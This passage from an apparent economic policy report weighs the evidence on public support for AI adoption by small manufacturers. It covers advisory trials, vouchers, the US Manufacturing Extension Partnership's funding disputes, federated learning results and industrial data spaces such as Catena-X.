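There was also some evidence that sales, profits and output per worker grew over the next three years at the firms advised in groups. The effects on the firms with their own consultants were smaller and not clearly different from zero. It is odd that the cheaper help should work better, and with about 50 firms in each arm, the difference could be due to chance. But Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* describes impacts that persisted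 over ten years.

Advising firms in groups might work well for machine learning. Machine shops have similar order systems and make similar mistakes in recording hours, so an engineer could teach ten of them together to test a quoting model in the time it would take to visit two or three. The main difficulty is that shops bidding for the same work will not want to show each other their prices, so an adviser might have to group firms from different regions or trades. Groups would help less with cameras, because the lighting and mounting differ from one bench to the next.

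### Vouchers and chatbots

Some governments give firms vouchers and let them choose their own adviser. In 2004 the Netherlands had many more applicants than vouchers, so it allocated them by lottery, which created a randomised trial. Each voucher paid for up to €7,500 of work by a public research institute. Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg compared winners with losers and found that of every ten vouchers, eight funded projects that would not otherwise have happened, one funded a project the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused.

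Thus vouchers can make small firms buy expertise they would not have bought otherwise, but this does not show that the expertise helps. The British charity Nesta ran a similar lottery in Manchester called Creative Credits, with vouchers worth £4,000 for design, marketing and other creative services. Six months later, winners were more innovative and their sales had grown faster, but after a year the difference was no longer significant.

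*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports a trial of AI business advice with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave half the owners an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they consulted through WhatsApp, and the rest a standard business guide. After five months there was no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start gained a little over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

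Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. Newer models give better advice than GPT-4 did, but an owner would still have to choose which suggestions to follow. Most of these businesses were tiny and few resembled a factory, so the percentages do not apply to small manufacturers, but how owners choose and carry out advice might matter there too. A chatbot could give the owner of the machining shop ten sensible ideas, including a quoting model and a vibration sensor on every spindle, and the shop would gain or lose depending on which the owner tried first.

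### How large a trial of AI support would have to be

The number of small manufacturers needed for a trial of AI vouchers or AI training depends greatly on which outcome the trial measures. If 10% of small plants would use industrial AI without a voucher and 20% would with one, a trial of about 200 firms with vouchers and 200 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Effects on productivity are much harder to detect because productivity varies so much for other reasons. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² firms, where δ is the effect and σ is the standard deviation across firms. If productivity growth among small plants has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and AI raises average growth by five points, each group needs 16 × 64, or about 1,000 firms. If only a third of the firms that receive a voucher use it, the average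 effect falls to a third and the number needed rises ninefold, to about 9,000 per group.

Governments can therefore find out fairly cheaply whether support raises adoption, but they need a very large trial to find out whether it raises productivity. They could instead measure outcomes that the technology affects more directly, such as the share of faulty parts that reach customers or the gap between quoted and actual hours. These vary less for unrelated reasons than productivity does. The Indian trial succeeded with 20 plants partly because the researchers collected such figures every week.

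### Comparing clients with other firms

Most programmes never randomise. Their evaluators compare clients with similar firms that received no help, which leaves the problem of selection.

Suppose a region has 1,000 machine shops. In 200 of them, an ambitious owner is buying equipment and looking for customers, and productivity grows by 10% over five years. In the other 800, productivity does not grow. An advisory service attracts 100 of the ambitious shops and 40 of the others. Even if the service has no effect, its clients' productivity grows by 7.1% on average, while that of the other 860 shops grows by 1.2%. Comparing the two groups would therefore suggest that the service produced a gain of six percentage points.

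Selection can also make advice look less effective than it is. A shop that has just lost its largest customer may ask for help, and its sales may then fall despite good advice. Evaluators can match firms by size, industry and past growth, but not by the owner's ambition, which isn't in official records.

The classic study concerns the American Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), a network of publicly supported centres that advise small manufacturers. In 1999 the Census Bureau economist Ron Jarmin linked client lists to official plant records and compared clients with non-clients from 1987 to 1992. Labour productivity grew by between 3.4% and 16% more at client plants, depending on the statistical method. Some of his methods tried to correct for selection by modelling which plants became clients. The wide range shows how much the estimate depends on that correction, and the six-point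 gap in the invented region would fall well within it.

Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues re-examined the programme in 2018 using plant records from 2002 to 2007. Clients generally did better on productivity and sales per worker, with exceptions for some plant sizes, industries and types of service. The most robust result was for plants with fewer than 20 employees, whose productivity grew faster than that of similar non-clients in every version of the analysis. Clients were also more likely to survive, but this may partly reflect the fact that owners who expect to close soon seldom hire advisers.

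The smallest plants gained most consistently, which is encouraging because they are the least likely to employ an engineer. But at the time the centres mostly taught lean manufacturing (methods for cutting waste, stock and waiting time), quality systems and similar skills. The studies suggest that an outside adviser can help a small plant run better, but they do not test whether an adviser can make its use of machine learning profitable.

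### Equipment grants in Britain and South Korea

Britain's Made Smarter programme began with a £20 million pilot in North West England. A small manufacturer meets a technology specialist, draws up a plan and can apply for a grant of up to £20,000, which it must match. Managers can also take a leadership course, and students can join the firm for a digital project. The design follows economists' advice that funding for equipment works better when combined with skills.

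The programme is difficult to evaluate, however. The jobs and extra output it publicises are largely forecasts by the firms that received grants. Those firms had also found the programme, completed the plan and put up their own money, so they would probably have invested in something without a grant. It would be fairer to compare them with firms that narrowly missed a grant, which made the same effort and had plans of similar quality.

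South Korea has gone much further, setting a target of 30,000 smart factories by 2022 and meeting it by paying up to about half of small and medium-sized firms' costs. In 2019 the Ministry of SMEs and Startups reported that roughly 5,000 participating firms had raised productivity by 30% and quality by 43%, and cut costs by 16%. The typical effect is probably smaller, since few owners would otherwise need a subsidy.

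The ministry's figures compare firms before and after the project, so they also reflect other changes in those years, such as a new contract or a busier economy. Officials selected the applicants, presumably favouring firms that seemed likely to succeed. Most of the factories reached only the programme's basic level, at which software records production and tracks batches. This is digitisation rather than machine learning, though it would give a plant the records it needs for machine learning later.

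### Why clients report such large gains

Most of the figures that supporters of extension services quote come from the services' clients. *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of a bill to protect the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), credits the programme with $152.2 billion in new sales, $34.2 billion in cost savings and 1.7 million retained jobs since 1988. Industrial Distribution's *President's 2027 Budget to Kill Manufacturing Extension Partnership* gives a figure of $15 billion for the 2024 financial year alone. Congress gave the programme about $175 million that year, so each federal dollar would have produced about $86.

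Such totals are usually too high. Clients have to guess how much of their sales they owe to the help, and those who have just enjoyed working with an adviser tend to overestimate it. Firms that gained nothing are less likely to reply. Owners count a job as "retained" if they believe it would otherwise have gone, which payroll records cannot confirm.

Sales also overstate what the economy gains, even when clients answer the survey honestly. If the machining shop wins $500,000 of orders after an adviser helps it get a quality certificate, it might spend $200,000 of that on metal and outside services. If $400,000 of the orders would otherwise have gone to another American shop, the country gains even less.

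Client reports are still useful for comparing two services, as long as the same bias affects both. They can also show where help failed, because an owner who has abandoned a system has no reason to hide it if asked.

### How an American extension centre works

The MEP dates from 1988 and has 51 centres, one in each state and one in Puerto Rico. NIST runs the programme but not the centres, which belong to universities, non-profit bodies or state governments. An adviser visits a plant, looks for problems and proposes a project. A consultant or the centre's staff then carry it out, usually for a fee. Federal money can cover at most half of a centre's costs, and the rest must come from fees, state grants or contributions in kind. Small and medium-sized manufacturers must hold most of the seats on a centre's board, and board members may not sell services to the centre.

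The network has just over 1,440 advisers and experts for about 235,000 manufacturing firms with fewer than 500 employees, or one for every 163 firms. If they divided their time equally, each firm would get about a day and a half a year. Lending a firm an engineer for one day a fortnight would take 26 days a year, so the whole network could do that for about 14,000 firms, or 6% of the total, if it did nothing else. Extension centres can help many firms choose a system, but they could maintain systems for only a few. Teaching firms in groups, as in Colombia, would let each adviser reach more firms.

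Until this year, much of what centres taught resembled what the consultants taught in India. NIST's *Manufacturing Extension Partnership Center State Competition*, the July 2026 rules for choosing who runs 14 of the centres, describes such work as "non-strategic day-to-day activities" and gives lean manufacturing, growth services and help with payroll as examples. Centres must instead help small manufacturers adopt advanced technology, including robotics, AI, automation and 3D printing. They must also choose priority industries and involve lenders, colleges, and suppliers of robots and AI agents.

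The rules still mention process improvements, so centres may be able to keep some of the older work. But the change of emphasis moves the programme away from the kind of help with the best evidence. It could also undermine its own aim, since older plants in McElheran and colleagues' data tended to lose management routines as they used more AI. If a centre sells a camera system to a shop that does not count its scrap, nobody will know whether the system helps.

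Suppliers know their products and can lend equipment for a trial, but working with them makes it awkward for the centre to tell a small shop that a vendor's system missed too many faults, or that a spreadsheet would do. A small shop most needs an adviser who can say such things.

### Funding since 2025

The Trump administration has tried to end the programme while Congress has kept funding it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, cut off funding to centres in ten states. Later that year NIST told centres that it would stop funding them because the programme did not fit the Commerce Secretary's priorities, according to IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress' Allocation*.

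Congress nevertheless approved $175 million for 2026, the same as in 2025. Lawmakers forbade any cut in the number of active centres and directed at least 85% of the money to them, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The President signed the act on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). His 2027 budget again proposed no funding for the programme, calling it "underperforming and unnecessary" (Manufacturing Dive). The House bill for 2027 keeps the $175 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

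NIST meanwhile held two competitions to run centres. The earlier one covered eight states: Idaho, Illinois, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Washington, West Virginia and Wisconsin. NIST offered about $27.8 million a year in total and asked for comprehensive extension services, without the later emphasis on AI and robotics. *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* (IndustryWeek, April 2026) reported that eight states' centres still had no contract.

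By July the Commerce Department was withholding money from centres across the country. Semafor's *Senators want to restore manufacturing program cut by Trump* cited an estimate that 90% of centres had frozen hiring or laid off staff, and reported that six had closed in Ohio. The same month, NIST opened the second competition, which covered 13 states and Puerto Rico and offered $46.5 million in the first year. California was to receive the most ($15.6 million) and Alaska the least ($706,300).

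NIST (2026) announced the results on 15 September, awarding more than $30 million to centres in 11 states and Puerto Rico. Two of the 13 states are therefore missing. California is probably one of them, because the other 13 places were to share only $30.8 million. Putre's *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored* (2026) reports that Ohio's centre is back, but that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association will run it instead of the state. Montana State University received nearly $840,000, which NIST could renew each year up to a total of $4.2 million, according to MATR's *Manufacturing extension at Montana State awarded $840,000* (2026).

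NIST has committed money for the first year only. A centre that may lose half its budget next autumn will find it hard to recruit engineers, who have other offers, and may hesitate to promise a shop that someone will come back when the camera drifts.

The funding interruptions could provide better evidence about what the programme achieves. If contract dates, and not the health of local industry, decided which centres lost funding, economists could compare small plants in those states with small plants elsewhere. That would avoid the selection problem, because owners had no say in which centres lost funding. The effect would be faint, though, because most small manufacturers are not clients and NIST gave some centres another year's funding from its 2025 budget.

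### The G7 blueprint

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, promised in June 2025 to help small firms adopt AI. *The SME AI adoption blueprint* followed in December and covers broadband, computing and data, business strategy, skills, finance and regulation. Its recommendations are sensible, but they are worded as things "G7 countries should" do and include no budgets, deadlines or adoption targets, so they commit the governments to very little.

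Several of the blueprint's measures match the evidence from trials. It recommends combining loans and grants with advice from a single contact, such as a chamber of commerce or local bank. It also suggests that small firms train staff together, hire experts jointly and take on AI specialists through internships or residencies.

The blueprint also divides small firms into four types by how complex their AI tools are and how widely they use them. The least advanced, "AI Novices", try ready-made tools on isolated tasks. Complicated incentives will do little for them if they lack basic digital systems, and the blueprint recommends raising awareness and providing cheap connections and entry-level training instead. "AI Explorers" try customised systems on a small scale and need data, computing and specialists. Most small manufacturers are probably novices at best, so a grant for an inspection system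 would currently suit few of them.

### Adoption, productivity or spending on equipment

A subsidy that covers half the price of a system will almost certainly raise spending on that system, but whether it does any good depends on which firms respond. Suppose an inspection system costs £40,000 over its life and a grant pays £20,000 of that. Each of four shops buys the system if it expects to save more than it has to pay.

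| Shop | Expected saving | Actual saving | Buys without the grant | Buys with the grant | What the grant adds to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60,000 | £60,000 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| B | £30,000 | £30,000 | No | Yes | −£10,000 |
| C | £30,000 | £60,000 | No | Yes | +£20,000 |
| D | £15,000 | £15,000 | No | No | Nothing |

Shop A receives the grant for a purchase it would have made anyway. An adoption survey would count shops B and C as successes, but B has bought a £40,000 system to save £30,000. Only C, whose owner underestimated the system's value, justifies the grant. An adviser who spent a few days measuring C's scrap might have persuaded the owner for much less than £20,000, and would have told B not to buy.

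There are also good arguments for subsidising B. Its neighbours may learn from its experience, or a vendor may need early customers before it can lower its price. In the Indian follow-up, however, practices hardly spread between firms, which casts doubt on the first argument. Programmes could get more for their money by making grant recipients publish what the system cost, what it caught and why they kept it or gave it up.

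The trials and comparison studies most strongly support advice, which raised productivity in India and probably in small American plants. The Dutch lottery shows that vouchers can increase the use of outside experts. Evidence that equipment grants make small manufacturers more productive is much weaker and comes mostly from the programmes that award them.

Timing makes the results harder to interpret. Productivity can fall after a firm adopts a new technology before it rises (the productivity J-curve), so an evaluation one year after a grant might measure a plant at its lowest point. A client survey in the same month might be favourable because the owner is still enthusiastic. Evaluators who can visit only once should probably wait three years, then start by checking whether the system is still in use.

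## Shared data, test facilities and computing: pilots and programmes

Besides giving individual firms advice and grants, governments and industry groups pay for resources that many firms share, such as a jointly trained model, a test line or a supercomputer. Sharing spreads fixed costs and could in principle give small plants the examples of defects they lack.

### One round of federated learning

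Federated learning trains one model on several firms' data without the firms sharing their raw data. A server sends each firm a copy of the model. Each firm trains its copy on its own examples and returns only the updated parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The server averages these, giving more weight to firms with more examples, and sends out the result for the next round.

Suppose the model has a single parameter. Firm A trains its copy on 100 examples and gets a value of 0.2. Firm B trains its copy on 300 examples and gets 0.6. The server calculates (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5, and both firms start the next round from 0.5. Real models have thousands or millions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each. In general, if firm k has n_k of the n total examples and its trained value is θ_k, the new parameter is the sum of (n_k / n) × θ_k over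 all firms.

Each firm still has to collect and label its own examples, and all the firms have to use the same labelling standard. If one firm's inspector rejects a one-millimetre scratch and another's accepts it, the shared model will learn a rule that neither firm uses.

### Results on factory data

In the experiment closest to the machining shop, *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026) estimated wear on the edge of a milling tool, either from force, vibration and sound recordings or from photographs of the edge. They divided the histories of seven tools among three simulated sites and tested the models on three other tools. With sensor data, the sites' own models had average errors of 19, 33 and 28 micrometres. The federated model's average error was 17.9 micrometres, compared with 16.4 for a model trained on all the data together,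 so federated training gave most of the benefit of pooling.

The site that started with three tools cut its sensor error by only 7%, while one that started with two cut its sensor error by 46%. With photographs, all three sites cut their error by at least 37%.

The test was easier than predicting wear in a job shop would be. All the data came from one research collection, and the researchers left out four tools because they had cut a different material. The sensor model also used the tool's previous wear measurement, which a shop would have to take itself. Preparing the data carefully mattered about as much as pooling it. Removing the stretches in which the tool was moving through air reduced the pooled model's error from 26.2 to 16.4 micrometres. With the same step, the average site working alone had an error of 26.7 micrometres.

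In *FedTR*, Sathiamoorthy, Huai and colleagues (2026) used 377 photographs of HP ink cartridges to train a model to find the text on labels, as a step towards spotting misprints. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed text and false detections. A model pretrained on 858,750 artificial images scored 0.248 on the cartridges. Training it further on one simulated plant's 100 pictures raised that to 0.686, and federated training across three plants raised it to between 0.718 and 0.726. The plant's own pictures therefore improved the score far more than the other plants' pictures did. The federated models also scored higher than a model trained on the three plants' pooled pictures, but the validation set had only about 38 pictures, so these small differences may be chance.

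| Task | Measure | Each site alone | Federated | Pooled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wear from sensors | Average error, micrometres | 19.2 to 33.3 | 17.9 | 16.4 | Khan and colleagues |
| Tool wear from photographs | Average error, micrometres | 30.0 to 52.7 | 18.7 | 18.1 | Khan and colleagues |
| Finding text on labels | F1 | 0.686 | 0.718 to 0.726 | 0.701 | Sathiamoorthy and colleagues |

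*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) reports that federated training reduced squared prediction errors at three chemical plants by 63%, 78% and 50% compared with training at each plant alone. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, but the typical error still fell substantially, by roughly 39%, 53% and 29%. The plant with the largest error when training alone improved the most.

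The choice of method can matter more than whether firms pool their data. In *Federated Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection in Industrial Automation*, Nosrati, Uray and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in recordings from a laboratory device that imitated a pick-and-place robot. Federated training raised one method's score from 37% to 56% and lowered another's from 50% to 36%. They did not test models trained at one site alone, so a factory cannot judge from these results whether joining would be worthwhile.

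Some reported advantages of federated training do not come from sharing data. In *Federated Action Recognition for Smart Worker Assistance Using FastPose* (2025), a model that recognises workers' movements was right 73.4% of the time after federated training and 57.1% after pooled training on the same data. The paper attributes the gain to combining several separately trained models, which a firm that held all the data could do by itself.

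### When the firms' products differ

In the worked example, suppose A makes aluminium brackets, where the best value is 0.2, and B makes cast-iron housings, where it is 0.6. The weighted average of 0.5 is 0.1 from B's best value and 0.3 from A's. A gets the worse fit because it has fewer examples, so its value counts for less in the average.

Image inspection can have a similar problem. According to *FedDyMem* (2025), a model trained on one firm's good parts may treat another firm's good parts as suspicious, and averaging the firms' models may blur what each had learned about normal parts. In *Federated Learning Based on Fuzzy Fusion Rules*, sites held differing data from a chemical process. A model trained on their pooled data diagnosed 98.5% of cases correctly, compared with 95.5% for a federated method designed for such differences and less for simply averaging the sites' models.

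Uneven numbers of good and faulty examples also cause problems. *FedMamba-ChebKAN* cites an earlier experiment on faulty bearings in which the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 60.47% when some classes had 23 times as many examples as others. At a 2% scrap rate, the machining shop has 49 good pieces for every faulty one.

Similar products cause less difficulty. When Sathiamoorthy and colleagues gave two simulated plants different generations of ink cartridge, the system still read 94.2% of words correctly, compared with 95.5% when both plants had the same generation.

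After the last round, each firm can also continue training the shared model on its own data so that it fits the firm's products better, but someone has to do this work. For visible surface faults, using a general pretrained model is usually simpler than pooling data. Federated learning, like pooling by a machine builder, seems most useful where many shops own the same equipment.

### The crystal-counting pilot

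Ji and colleagues at Purdue and Harvard universities built a crystal-counting tool that also tested how a manufacturer might share data with outsiders. The manufacturer grows food crystals from tiny seeds in a liquid. If a sample has the wrong number of seeds, stopping the batch early saves the cost of the later stages. Four times a day, a different operator spent about five minutes counting the seeds in only one-ninth of a microscope image.

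The researchers needed the images to build a tool, but manufacturers worry that competitors will learn how they work. The team therefore used MyDataCan, a platform that a Harvard laboratory had built to give consumers control of their personal data. Each firm has a private store on the platform. The firm sends its images to a model for analysis and gets the results back in the same store. In Ji and colleagues' design, encryption stops both the platform and other users from reading the data. To analyse several firms' data together, the platform can create a virtual computer and destroy it afterwards.

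To use the counting tool, an operator chooses an image in a web browser, and a program on an Amazon server counts the crystals and returns the number. The program probably works on the unencrypted image, because neural networks normally take much longer to analyse encrypted ones.

Operators now analyse the whole image in about 30 seconds, and the manufacturer uses the tool every day. That saves 18 minutes a day, or about 75 hours over a year of 250 working days. At $35 an hour, the time is worth about $2,600, far less than the work of two university teams would cost at market rates. More accurate counts may be worth more than the time saved. If seeds are scattered at random and a ninth of the image holds 25, a count of that ninth will typically be off by five, or 20%, while a count of the full image, which would hold 225, would be off by 15, or 7%.

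That improvement depends on the model counting correctly, and the paper reports no accuracy score. Operators still occasionally recount by hand, so the researchers made the tool outline each crystal in bright green. Every figure comes from the team that built the tool. The manufacturer may not be small, since it makes crystals on a large scale and wants to use the tool in other factories.

The pilot is good evidence that a firm will show its images to academics it trusts, and that operators will use what the academics build. The researchers did not combine data from several manufacturers, so whether competitors would pool their images on the same platform is still untested.

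### Industrial data spaces

An industrial data space is a set of common formats, digital identities and rules that lets companies exchange data directly, without a central store. Catena-X, an association founded in 2021, serves the car industry. Its members include BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen Group companies and Microsoft. The association sets the standards, and Cofinity-X, a joint venture of several large members, runs the core services under a mandate that lasts until 2028. The German government's Manufacturing-X initiative aims to spread the idea to other industries, such as chemicals and semiconductors.

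Companies use the system to exchange quality certificates, carbon footprints, records of which batch went into which part, and demand forecasts. Hardly any of this is training data. If the machining shop supplied carmakers, it could upload its quality certificate once instead of to each customer's website. The system could still help with machine learning indirectly. Tracing a part requires a digital record of its batch, which a model would also need, and a customer that reports faults would give the shop labels it cannot produce itself.

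Catena-X director Hanno Focken says that more than half of the world's top 100 car-parts suppliers are live on the network and about 1,000 companies are joining (Beecham, 2026, *China Speed*). Neither figure shows how many small suppliers take part. The Catena-X association had aimed to attract more than 1,000 new suppliers in 2025 alone (Automotive World, *Catena-X*), so it may be behind schedule.

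Access to Catena-X is cheap even for small firms. Cofinity-X's *Pricing for your Catena-X access* lists €1,500 a year for a firm with revenue under €100 million and fewer than 20 data partners, and €10,500 for one with revenue above €5 billion. A manufacturer with sales of €6 million would pay 0.025% of its sales, more than 100 times the share that a €5 billion company pays.

Connecting the shop's own systems probably costs much more. Catena-X's *€23 million Data Space Accelerator launched to fast-track SME integration* (2026) describes a German government scheme that pays companies up to €15,000 for exchanging certificates with at least one partner and up to €15,000 more for a second use. Even if the whole budget went to suppliers, it would cover only about 770 firms at the full €30,000 each. Participants have to finish by the end of 2026.

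The scheme is also a study of the value of data spaces, and firms must answer a survey to be paid. Only firms that complete the work are paid, so those that give up have little reason to reply. The survey will therefore probably make joining a data space look easier than it is.

### Why rivals and suppliers hold back

A shared photograph of a part can reveal its design and the customer it is for. Suppliers also worry about what their customers could learn from shared data. If a carmaker saw that a machining shop's scrap had fallen from 2% to 1%, it might ask for a lower price. Focken observes that Western companies guard data as a commercial asset and that competition law restricts some exchanges. Brechtel, Petrik and Hölzle (2025) found that most industrial firms are not yet willing to share data with several others at once.

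Even without those risks, the benefits are unequal. Under the square-root rule, firm A, with 100 examples, would halve its avoidable error by pooling with B. Firm B, with 300, would cut its avoidable error by only 13%, and it would make a competitor's model as good as its own. B would be sensible to refuse unless A paid it or offered something else. Small firms of equal size would benefit more equally, but a pool of them needs many members to collect enough examples.

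For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people working on federated learning between organisations. Researchers have concentrated on technical problems such as reducing communication between computers, but those interviewed more often described organisational ones, including low awareness, the cost of the systems, unclear privacy rules and distrust between partners. The interviewees worked mainly in health care, finance and research rather than manufacturing. Trust may be harder to build among machine shops than among hospitals, because hospitals seldom bid against each other for the same order.

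Contracts can help by naming a neutral coordinator and limiting what each party may do with the data. A contract could forbid the carmaker to use scrap figures in price talks, but the shop would struggle to prove a breach. Some interviewees favoured requiring members to contribute similar amounts of data. That would stop firms from taking more than they give, but it could shut out the smallest shops, which need the data most.

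Firms may also want to encrypt their model parameters, because a recipient can sometimes reconstruct training images from them. In the worked round, A would send the server 100 × 0.2 = 20 and B would send 300 × 0.6 = 180. Suppose they first agree on a secret number, 57, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 77 and 123, adds them to get 200 and divides by 400 to get 0.5, without learning either firm's value. The method needs at least three firms that do not collude, because with only two, A can work out B's value from the average. Even with encryption, B is still improving a competitor's model.

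Customer pressure is the strongest of these forces. According to Focken, BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz are making participation in Catena-X a condition of new supplier contracts. EIT Manufacturing's *Share your data or lose the contract* adds that three EU regulations will require suppliers to provide verified emissions data. But a supplier under pressure will share what the contract requires, mostly certificates and carbon figures.

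Catena-X's rules may work against joint training. Under its "one-up/one-down" principle, a company exchanges data only with its direct suppliers and customers. This reassures suppliers because it keeps competitors out, but competitors such as two shops making similar parts for the same carmaker are the firms whose training examples would be worth combining. Catena-X's *New Working Group "N-Tier Data & Supply Chain Network Transparency"* describes plans to allow some visibility beyond direct partners while protecting business secrets.

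### Innovation hubs

European Digital Innovation Hubs are regional partnerships, typically of research institutes, universities and business associations, that help small firms and public bodies adopt digital technology. A small manufacturer can try out equipment before investing in it and get help finding finance, according to Ideal-ist's summary of a 2026 call for new hubs. The firm usually pays little or nothing, because EU and national funds cover most of the cost.

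By mid-May 2025 the EDIH Network had served almost 21,500 small and medium-sized firms, providing each with fewer than two services on average. The count covers all industries, but even if every client were a manufacturer, the hubs would have reached only about 1% of the EU's 2.2 million manufacturing enterprises. CEPIS's *DIGITAL Shows Strong Results In Driving Europe’s Digital Transformation*, which draws on the interim evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme, the hubs' funder, reports that 169 hubs supported more than 90,000 companies and organisations. The number of clients can hardly have quadrupled so quickly, so the larger figure probably includes people or firms that only attended events. The programme's €8.16 billion budget for 2021 to 2027 also pays for supercomputers and training in digital skills.

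The hubs measure progress by asking clients to complete a questionnaire on their digital maturity before and after receiving help. In the EDIH Network's *Digital Maturity Assessment Tool* (2024), 90% of firms scored higher the second time, and those that started lowest improved most. There was no comparison group, and firms were digitising in those years anyway. The lowest starters' scores would also have risen without any help. If a firm that deserves 40 points scores 30 because the person answering was unsure of the questions, it will probably score nearer 40 next time. The network also asked why some firms' scores had dropped by 10 to 40 points.

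*Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026), published by Technopolis Group, found, among other problems, low awareness of the programme and difficulty in combining regional, national and European funds. Combining funds is hardest for firms with no staff to handle applications.

Two small companies described in Industrial News' *AI-powered factory gap* show what a hub can do at its best. Canmartex, a Spanish maker of textile machinery, worked with a hub on a system that monitors knitting and predicts defects. The project received nearly €92,000 in grants, and defects fell by more than 60% in tests. Innocode, a Finnish firm with fewer than ten employees, developed a sensor that learns a machine's normal sound and warns of changes. The firm estimates that the hub's contacts saved it 1 to 1.5 person-years of sales effort.

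These are the firms' own accounts of successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical client. Both companies also sell their systems to other factories, so helping such a vendor may do more for small manufacturers than advising one factory. A hub's main value to the machining shop would be a few days of an engineer's judgement, which would ease the shortage of staff but not replace a maintenance technician or keep a camera working afterwards.

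### Test lines and research institutes

The EU also funds testing and experimentation facilities, where developers try AI products under realistic conditions before selling them. The one for manufacturing, AI-MATTERS, started in 2023 with sites in eight countries and a budget of about €60 million over five years. A firm can bring a robot or an inspection system to a working test line, with engineers there to help, and small firms generally pay less.

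A developer will usually gain more from a test facility than a machining shop will. The shop wants to know whether a camera works on its own parts under its own lamps, and a test elsewhere can only partly show that. But test facilities could help small plants prove that an inspection system catches enough faults. If ten shops each lent a facility 100 faulty pieces, it could test a vendor's system on 1,000. If the system caught 900, its true catch rate could be estimated at about 88% to 92%, compared with 83% to 94% if it caught 90 of one shop's 100 pieces. The shops would have to part with scrap for a few weeks, which most owners would probably mind less than handing over production data.

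A facility that did this could also be evaluated fairly cheaply. If more shops applied than it could serve, it could choose among them by lottery, as the Dutch voucher scheme did, and later ask winners and losers what they had bought and whether it still worked.

Manufacturing USA is a network of US institutes in which companies, universities and government share research. MxD in Chicago works on digital manufacturing, the ARM Institute in Pittsburgh on robotics, and CESMII in Los Angeles on sensors and factory data. Federal agencies pay part of the cost, and members and states pay the rest. Companies join for an annual fee, which is usually lower for small firms. Members can take part in projects, train staff and see results before outsiders do.

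A 40-person shop would struggle to use most of that. Projects often last a year or more, and the shop would have to send someone to meetings who is needed at the machines. The institutes' public reports mostly count members, projects and people trained, which cannot show whether small members do better than similar non-members. Small manufacturers are more likely to benefit when results reach them through a product or an extension centre. The crystal-counting tool followed such a route, since its federal research grant was part of the Manufacturing USA effort and university staff did the technical work.

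### Free computing

AI Factories are European centres built around public supercomputers. They offer computing time, data services and technical support, and small firms and start-ups can apply for free access. Council of the EU documents from 2026 list them among the major investments under way, along with JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany.

For the machining shop, computing is about the cheapest part of an AI system. If the shop retrains an inspection model every month, and each run takes two hours on a rented processor at $3 an hour, it pays $72 a year. Applying for free time on a supercomputer would cost $280 if it took the inspector one day at $35 an hour. In the cost model by Svanberg and colleagues, a firm with free data and free computing still has to pay for engineers.

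Free computing time is much more useful to vendors and machine builders that train large models than to most small manufacturers, which would benefit if those companies passed on the savings. A few small manufacturers run heavy simulations, for example of how metal flows in a forging die, and could use the time directly. For most others, an AI Factory's engineers are probably more useful than its processors, provided they are willing to work on basic data problems, such as finding out why the order system has no record of actual machining hours.
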